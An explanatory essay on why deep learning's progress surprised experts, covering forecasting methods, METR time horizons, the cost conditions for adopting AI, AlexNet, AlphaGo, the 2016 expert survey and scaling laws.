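# Why deep learning's progress surprised experts, and what unexpected gains mean for AI's uses and for work

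## How AI progress is forecast, and what makes an application feasible

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Since 2012 it has produced systems that recognise photographs, play Go, write text and software, and prove mathematical theorems. Many of these abilities arrived earlier than specialists had predicted. But people also expected deep learning to change some kinds of work within a few years, and those changes came later than predicted. Forecasting what a system can do in a test takes different tools from forecasting whether anybody will gain by using it.

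### Training, compute and benchmarks

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has many billions of them. To train a network, developers give it an example, compare its output with the right answer, and express the difference as a single number called the loss. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats the process many times with more examples. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the word (or piece of a word) that comes next. Developers don't program the resulting abilities themselves. They know the loss they are reducing, but they don't know in advance which tasks will become possible as it falls, which is a large part of why AI progress is hard to forecast.

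Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. It grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. Forecasters like it because it depends on chips and budgets, which companies plan years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, counts compute trends among the inputs that are truly useful for forecasting.

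Researchers measure what a trained model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which they also use to compare AI systems over time. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates better systems from worse ones. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Benchmarks are also a biased sample of the work people want done. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that designers often select tasks on which current models do badly, sometimes by using the best models of the day to filter the candidates. New benchmarks therefore start with low scores partly because of how their tasks were chosen, and a first score of 5% doesn't mean that high scores are decades away.

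Benchmark scores are mostly useful for ranking systems. A model that scores 60% is probably better at the skills the tasks require than one that scores 40%, but going from 40% to 60% isn't necessarily as hard, or as useful, as going from 60% to 80%. The unsolved tasks may be far harder than the solved ones. Or they may all require one missing skill, in which case the score jumps as soon as a model has it.

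### Forecasts, surprise and baselines

AI forecasts come from expert surveys, prediction markets and other crowds, models based on compute, and extrapolation of measured trends. Whatever the method, a forecast is most useful as a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that the best score on a benchmark will be below 50% at the end of the year, an 80% chance that it will be between 50% and 70%, and a 10% chance that it will be higher. "About 60%" would be a worse forecast, because if the score turned out to be 75%, nobody could tell how wrong the forecast had been.

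Surprise, in this sense, means having given a low probability to what happened, and it can be measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compare statistical models using two standard scoring rules that work equally well for human forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, the log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability of the event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better on both. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, the log score is 2.3 and the Brier score is 0.81. If the forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the scores are 4.6 and 0.98. The log score penalizes forecasters much more heavily for treating the event as nearly impossible.

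Forecasting works only if the question makes clear what would count as the predicted event. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey that asked AI researchers two questions that might sound the same to someone outside the field. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

One miss is weak evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Suppose the score in the invented case does come in above 70%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose 10% events happen 10% of the time, will see that result one year in ten. Among forty such forecasts, a reader should expect about four misses of this kind, and a list of only those four would make good forecasting look bad. Results above the range in four successive years are much stronger evidence. If the years are independent, a calibrated forecaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of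 such a run. A forecaster who is systematically too cautious, so that results exceed the range half the time, has a 1 in 16 chance, which is 625 times as high. After one miss, the ratio is only 5. Misses on one side suggest bias, while misses scattered on both sides suggest that the ranges are too narrow.

The result of that calculation depends heavily on the misses being independent. One unforeseen advance in method can raise the scores on four benchmarks in the same year, and the four misses are then little more evidence than one. Forecasts can be scored only once they resolve, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

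A forecaster should also beat predictions that take no expertise. The simplest is that next year's best score will equal this year's. Another is that the trend will continue, but this depends on the scale used, which is easy to overlook. If the best score on a benchmark goes from 40% to 60% to 80% in successive years, a straight line puts the next one at 100%. A straight line drawn through the odds of success on a logarithmic scale, which can never reach 100%, puts it at about 91%. Extending a trend is simpler for quantities without a ceiling. Kwa and colleagues extended a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, and predicted that between mid-2028 and mid-2031 the systems would manage tasks that take a person a month. An expert who expects slower progress may be right, but needs a reason to think the trend will slow.

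### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. They work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and devised the measure because ordinary benchmarks saturate and don't put weak and strong models on a common scale.

To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them while being timed. The first version of the set had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies thirty times faster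 takes 8 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful human times, and used estimates where timings were missing.

Next, AI systems attempt each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a curve that relates success to task length:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each AI system. The probability of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the gap is fivefold, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 20% chance of success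 on five-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the system runs. On tasks it completes, the system is typically several times faster than a person. The human time is that of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often need less. The tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, unlike most jobs. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

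Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software and research, partly because of poor perception. The note's error bars are roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models because the tasks are starting to saturate. Saturation has become a pressing problem because measured 50% horizons have risen from about 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to more than a working day in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

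Unlike benchmark scores, the time horizon measures progress in roughly equal steps, but only over part of its range. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how difficult each task was for the systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that it nearly does over most of the range, but that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

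### When an application is feasible

A feasible application is a use for which an AI system is reliable enough and cheap enough. Both conditions fit into one inequality, with every term in money per task:

AI price + cost of checking + (error rate × cost per error) < cost of human work

Suppose a firm pays clerks $20 per invoice to compare suppliers' bills with contracts. An AI system would do it for $1, plus $5 for a spot check, and each mistake would cost an average of $100 in overpayments and the effort to recover them. With errors on 16% of invoices, the system costs 1 + 5 + 16 = $22 per invoice, and the firm keeps its clerks. If a new model cuts the error rate to 12%, the cost falls to $18 and the firm has reason to switch. On a benchmark, this would be a rise from 84% to 88%, which few people would notice. The previous rise, from 80% to 84%, had lowered the cost from $26 to $22, which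 was still more than the firm paid its clerks.

The break-even error rate here is 14%, but it depends on the other terms in the inequality. Even if the AI system were free, a 16% error rate would bring its total cost to $21, so price cuts alone could not have won the contract. If a mistake costs $300 instead of $100, the error rate has to fall below 5%, so a model that suits one firm can be useless to another. Clerks also make mistakes, and if they do so on 2% of invoices, the true human cost is $22 and the AI's break-even error rate rises to 16%.

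Real figures show much the same pattern. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, estimated the cost of a simple routine in which an expert runs the model once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough. Across 220 tasks, the human work cost an average of $361 per task and the review $86. Running the model cost less than a dollar, so the routine saves money only if more than about 24% of the outputs pass (86 divided by 361). GPT-4o's output was about 5,000 times cheaper than the expert's, but it passed only 12.5% of the time, so using it raised the average cost per task to about $402. With o4-mini, which passed 29.1% of the time, the cost was about $342, and with GPT-5, which passed 39% of the time, it was about $307.

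The calculation counts work as "passed" only if graders preferred it to a professional's, which is a stricter standard than many offices would set. But it leaves out catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is less than 2% of everything it produced. If review caught none of them, an average loss of around $3,000 each would cancel the saving.

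The calculation is simpler when checking an answer costs almost nothing, as with a puzzle whose solution a program can verify. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) divide the price of one attempt by its probability of success to get the expected cost of a correct answer, then compare that with an expert's fee. At 10 cents an attempt and a 5% success rate, a correct answer costs $2. If the success rate is zero, the cost is infinite at any price per attempt. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a benchmark's average success rate in it would be a mistake. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system tried the same METR task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent, so retrying after a failure often leads to another failure.

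In much professional work, checking takes the most effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this effort as rising ever more steeply as the checking becomes more thorough, because a first look catches the obvious errors but the rest take recomputation or a second expert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also considers delay. A venture capitalist may not learn for years whether a judgement was sound, and remains answerable for it throughout, even if the review took only a few hours.

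*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) turns this into a condition for adoption. Let v be the time spent on review and correction, as a share of the time the task takes by hand. Using AI makes financial sense for a producer when the cost of compute, including retries, is no more than the human wage bill for the task multiplied by (1 − v). If review and correction take as long as doing the task by hand, v is 1 and even free AI saves nothing. If they take a tenth of the time, the AI can cost up to 90% of the wage bill. Better or cheaper models raise the amount of computing a task can require and still be worth giving to AI. The number of tasks that become worthwhile with each improvement depends on how many were already close to meeting the condition, which can't be determined from a benchmark score.

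## 2012 to 2018: image recognition, Go and the first large expert survey

Before 2012, most computer vision researchers thought that people had to design object-recognition programs by hand. An engineer would choose which edges and textures to measure in a photograph and write code to measure them. A learning algorithm would then do only the last step, turning the measurements into a label. Few expected a neural network to learn the whole job from labelled pictures. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) changed their minds with *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In a prologue to a later reprint, the three recall that the field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

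The sceptics had some evidence. LeCun's networks were reading cheques for American banks by the mid-1990s, but they did badly on larger and more complex images, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Nobody could tell from those failures alone whether the method was wrong or the networks were too small.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist with no particular interest in neural networks, created the test. Her dataset, ImageNet, had 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Her team calculated that student labellers would need more than 18 years to build it, then finished in two years by hiring people online. From 2010 Li ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Programs made five guesses per image, and the top-5 error rate was the share of test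 images for which all five were wrong.

The winner of the 2010 ImageNet competition had an error rate of 28.2%, and the 2011 winner barely improved on it. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues won with 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra ImageNet pictures, but a single network without the extra pictures had an error rate of only 18.2%.

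The network, later called AlexNet, was a convolutional network, a type LeCun had developed two decades earlier. Such a network slides small filters across an image and uses the same weights at every position, so it needs far fewer weights than one that treats each position separately. The main difference from the 1990s was size. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

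Training a network that large takes many examples, which ImageNet supplied, and a great deal of arithmetic. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained theirs in five to six days on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many small calculations at once. According to Understanding AI, this was hundreds of times faster than using an ordinary processor, so the same run would have taken years on one.

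They also used some newer methods. Each unit in the network output the larger of zero and its input, instead of following a smooth curve that flattens at both ends, where training has almost no slope to follow. In a small test network, this made training six times faster. A technique called dropout switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step, which made it harder for the network to memorise the training images. Depth also mattered, as removing any of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about two percentage points.

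Anyone extrapolating from the 2010 and 2011 contests would have predicted little improvement. The speed of graphics processors and the size of labelled datasets were better clues, but few vision researchers saw these as the main limits on their field. Krizhevsky and colleagues did, and wrote that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and more data. By 2015 error rates had fallen by a further factor of three, though new methods and deeper networks also contributed.

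### Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves and replies, then scoring the resulting positions with a formula. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring positions because the value of a stone depends on the rest of the board.

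Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on the Go program Fuego, had concluded that it was best to skip evaluating positions entirely. Fuego used Monte Carlo tree search. In the simplest form of this method, a program repeatedly plays random moves from a position to the end of the game and counts the wins. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and after move B only 54%, the program rates A higher and spends more time exploring what follows it. Programs had improved quickly after researchers first tried this method around 2005, but Schaeffer and colleagues reported that progress had since slowed. The program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional, but only with a head start of four stones. Its programmer, Rémi Coulom, told *Wired* in 2014 that beating top players without a head start might take ten years.

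It took about two years. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* describes Lee as one of the top three players in the world. Lee had also misjudged the program; Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, quote him before the match as confident that he could win.

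AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network takes in the board as if it were an image and gives each legal move a probability. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained one on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. They then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy, having it play against its own earlier versions and adjusting its weights to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Without any search, the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program.

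A value network estimates who will win from a given position, the step Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended skipping. When DeepMind trained its network on complete human games, the network memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same outcome. So the team generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each.

During a match, the search repeatedly works its way down the tree of possible moves. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

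Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the policy network gives move A 40% and move B 5%. The bonus for A starts eight times as large as the bonus for B, but after seven visits to A the two are equal if B is still untried. The search will then try B, unless the results so far favour A. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game, and uses that average to update Q for every move on the path. After the search, it plays the move it has visited most.

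AlphaGo's policy network reduces how many moves the search considers, and its value network reduces how far ahead the search has to go. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had in its chess match.

Earlier Go programs were a poor guide because they all lacked a good way to judge positions. Their slowing progress showed the limits of random simulation, not what convolutional networks had achieved with photographs since 2012. DeepMind also had far more money and computing power than the small teams behind the older programs, but extra machines during play don't explain the result, since AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on a single machine. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, cites the president of the British Go Association, who called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". It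 was a jump from the existing trend, but that trend included no serious attempt by a large company. A forecaster who had allowed for one might have been wrong by only a few years.

### The 2016 survey and its milestones

Two months after Lee's defeat, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began collecting forecasts for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Those who replied were similar to those who didn't in seniority, citations and country of origin, though people with strong views may still have been more likely to answer.

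The survey included 32 specific milestones. Respondents each estimated when four of these would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve the milestone within a year if it chose to. This is a lower bar than practical use because it ignores cost. In the averaged forecasts, 20 of the 32 milestones had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

Levermore (2023) checked which milestones researchers had publicly reached by February 2023. The table shows some of them, with the year in which the averaged forecast reached a 50% probability.

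| Milestone | Even odds by | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | 2022 | No |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a person | 2024 | Yes |
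| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2024 | Yes |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | No |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | No |

Overall, the researchers did well. Levermore estimated that their forecasts implied that about nine milestones would be met by that date, and he counted ten. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

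But the total doesn't show that the experts erred in both directions. Levermore rounded 24 of the forecasts to 10%, and six of those milestones happened: generating video, transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining moves in games, and two kinds of question answering. He counted seven others as 50% forecasts, and three of them happened. The four that didn't were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. So the researchers were too cautious about language and too hopeful about games and robots. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. The rounding probably worsened the experts' score a little, but their knowledge of which tasks were easier doesn't seem to have helped much. The six tasks that arrived early are also closer to one surprise than six, since a single large language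 model can do most of them.

The Putnam forecast was a much larger miss. The median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of success within ten years. In November 2025, about 24 years ahead of the date in the table, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, on which the best human score was 90. The median respondent also gave the theorem-proving milestone a 5% chance within ten years. AI systems now prove important theorems, but the question also required them to come up with the theorems and to work autonomously, so they arguably haven't fully met it.

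Other verdicts also depend on the wording. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, and *Atari early*, by the survey's organisers, treated that milestone as reached, years ahead of the forecast. Levermore counted it as unmet three years later. The console had hundreds of games, so the verdict depends on what "all Atari games" means. The StarCraft question required the system to play from a video of the screen, which DeepMind's strong StarCraft program didn't do. After publication, Levermore revised his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining moves, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21, according to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. With only 32 forecasts, reversing the verdict on one 10% forecast changes the score by 0.025.

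The survey's Go question shows how quickly expectations moved. AlphaGo was already winning, so Grace and colleagues asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo had played about a hundred million against itself. The averaged forecast was that this harder task would take almost 18 years.

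### How the wording moved the answers

Grace and colleagues also asked when human-level AI would arrive. Most respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom (2016) had used a less strict definition in their 2012 and 2013 surveys, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which required a machine to match a typical human in most professions. A smaller group of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

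If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation shouldn't come later than high-level machine intelligence. But the averaged forecasts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and of full automation within 122. The median estimates of the chance within 20 years were 10% for high-level machine intelligence and 0.01% for full automation. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people in the smaller group first gave dates for four jobs, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They presumably still had that occupation in mind when asked about all occupations.

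Even with the same definition, the answers depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their median was 40 years away. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 40 years, and their median was 30%. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, the corresponding answers were ten years and 27.5%. But when Levermore checked ten milestones, asking for a probability had produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence about which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

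Respondents also disagreed widely. Those who studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. More than half of the people AI Impacts asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher.

All this makes the long-range dates weak evidence. The organisers repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between those two surveys, according to Sarma and colleagues. That was a real change of opinion, but it is much smaller than the 77-year gap between two questions that should have had similar answers. The narrower milestones are more useful because people can check them.

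### Driving and radiology

Forecasts about automated driving have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to automate, because they found it difficult to imagine anyone writing down the rules a driver follows. They were probably right about the rules, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need a complete set of them. In 2010 Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with occasional human help.

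Companies then promised too much. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and robotaxis now run in a limited number of cities.

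Self-driving cars have been delayed largely because their errors can kill people. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so 140,000 miles without a death is almost no evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. A demonstration can show that a car handles ordinary traffic, but the remaining work is in rare situations, and developers need many more miles just to find them.

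The researchers in the 2016 survey were more careful than the companies. Those who answered in years gave a 10% chance that machines could do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply by 2021, a 50% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2036. Driverless trucks are still rare, but the range is so wide that the forecast hasn't failed yet.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three authors, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but the number of radiologists grew. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing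 but not the direction.

Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures. Even on scans, a hospital saves little if a radiologist still has to read each one to check the program's answer. AI Impacts had similarly warned readers of the 2016 survey against confusing tasks with jobs, since the forecast date for "math research" as a task should be earlier than the date for the job of math researcher.

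## 2017 to 2021: scaling laws, GPT-3 and forecasts based on computing power

In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their image network to improve with faster chips and more data, but they couldn't say by how much. By 2020 researchers had formulas for estimating improvement in the loss, the number that training reduces. A laboratory could now estimate how well a language model would predict text before paying to train it, but not what the model would be useful for.

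### Scaling laws

Early evidence came from Baidu, a Chinese internet company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law when the training set grew, meaning that multiplying the data by a given factor always cut the error by the same percentage. If doubling the data cuts the error by 10%, doubling it again cuts the remaining error by another 10%. A power law forms a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes it easy to extend.

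A language model's loss is the same log score used to grade forecasters, applied to the model's prediction of each next word and averaged over a long text. A loss of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 20 equally likely words (e³ ≈ 20). Researchers call this number of words the perplexity.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, a range of over ten million to one. The network's depth and width made little difference within a wide range. For compute, the law has the form

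loss = a × C^(−0.05)

where C is the number of operations and a is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A model with a loss of 3 would improve to 2.67, and its perplexity would fall from 20 to about 14.5. The next tenfold increase would bring the loss to 2.38. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, so the improvement is reliable but very expensive.

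A developer also has to decide how to divide the compute between a larger model and more data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, and advised training very large models on fairly little data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states their rule as increasing N in proportion to C^0.73 and D in proportion to C^0.27, where C is the compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text.

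OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, fitted this advice. It had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a poor use of the compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their methods was to fit a formula that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, gives as

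L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's choice of words isn't fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little data. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when 1% more weights would reduce it as much as 1% more data. If α and β are about the same, N and D should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be 3.2 times as large.

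Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on a large scale. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025), trained on about 300 billion tokens. Their new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of compute. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It also needed less compute to run, because the compute required to produce a word grows with the number of weights.

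Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model with about 50 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The ratio isn't universal, though, and *Chinchilla Scaling* cites later work in which better data lowered it.

The correction matters for forecasting because the 2020 law fitted its data well but described only one way of training, and a better way got more from the same amount of compute. Anyone who took the fitted line as a limit would have been too pessimistic. There is also no accepted theory of how long such lines should stay straight. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law as still unclear. The main argument for extending the line is that it has held over a very wide range so far.

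### GPT-3 and the gap between loss and abilities

GPT-3 could do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, the text a user types in. A user might write three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, which GPT-3 would translate. Its weights didn't change, and OpenAI hadn't trained it separately as a translator. Until then, researchers usually trained a language model further on many labelled examples to get it to do a new task well.

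This makes sense in hindsight, because training text contains many lists, tables and question sheets, and a model that picks up the pattern on a page will predict the rest of the page better. Training therefore encourages this ability, but the ability has a tiny effect on the loss compared with everything else that affects it.

Suppose one word in 10,000 of a test text is the answer to a sum. A model that can't do arithmetic gives the right answer a 1% probability, for a loss of 4.6 on that word. A model that can do arithmetic gives it 90%, for a loss of 0.1. Learning arithmetic therefore lowers the average loss by 4.5/10,000, or 0.00045. In the earlier example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.33, which is about 700 times as much. A researcher who had predicted the total fall exactly could not tell from it whether the model had learned arithmetic.

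OpenAI later published figures showing that a forecaster could have predicted little about a model's abilities from its loss alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists the logarithm of the perplexity for several models. The values are much lower than in the examples above because he measured them on OpenAI's own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. That score is only 23% lower than GPT-3.5's, and Pachocki writes that it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would come at which value.

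These figures don't prove that the lower loss caused the mathematical ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts Pachocki's account but points out that everything else about the models was improving too. Even a strong link would have been of limited use in 2020, because nobody had yet seen a model with a loss that low. Forecasters could predict the loss from compute, but they had no formula for using the loss to predict which tasks a model could do. Researchers later disagreed about whether such "emergent abilities" appear suddenly.

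### The inputs to progress

Without that formula, many forecasters used the inputs to training as a stand-in for ability. Training compute depends on how much a company will spend, how many operations a dollar buys, and how long the company lets the training run. Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. If this year's methods need a third of the operations that last year's did, a run of 10^25 operations achieves as much as a run of 3 × 10^25 would have last year. Forecasters call this adjusted number, here 3 × 10^25, effective compute.

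*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute for leading models has grown about 3.6 times a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3.0 times. Multiplying these rates shows that effective compute has grown about 10.7 times a year, which over five years would be a 140,000-fold increase. It is often easier to add orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Compute contributes 0.56 a year and algorithms 0.48, for a total of just over one.

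Spending and hardware can't grow like this forever, and forecasters differ about how long they will. *The $100M Worker* (Pueyo, 2026) projects that spending will double every year until 2030 while computers improve by a factor of 2.5 each year. Together, these would increase computing power fivefold each year, faster than Epoch AI's figure for training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations. An Epoch AI analyst estimated that this would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had roughly 500,000 at the start of 2025, but also needed them for experiments and for serving customers. The analyst considered it unrealistic to increase compute a hundredfold every two years, which would require ten times the capacity each year.

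In pretraining, the initial training on text, OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still got a better model. By then, much progress came from work done after pretraining, such as training reasoning models by reinforcement learning and giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counts this progress among the main developments of the previous year.

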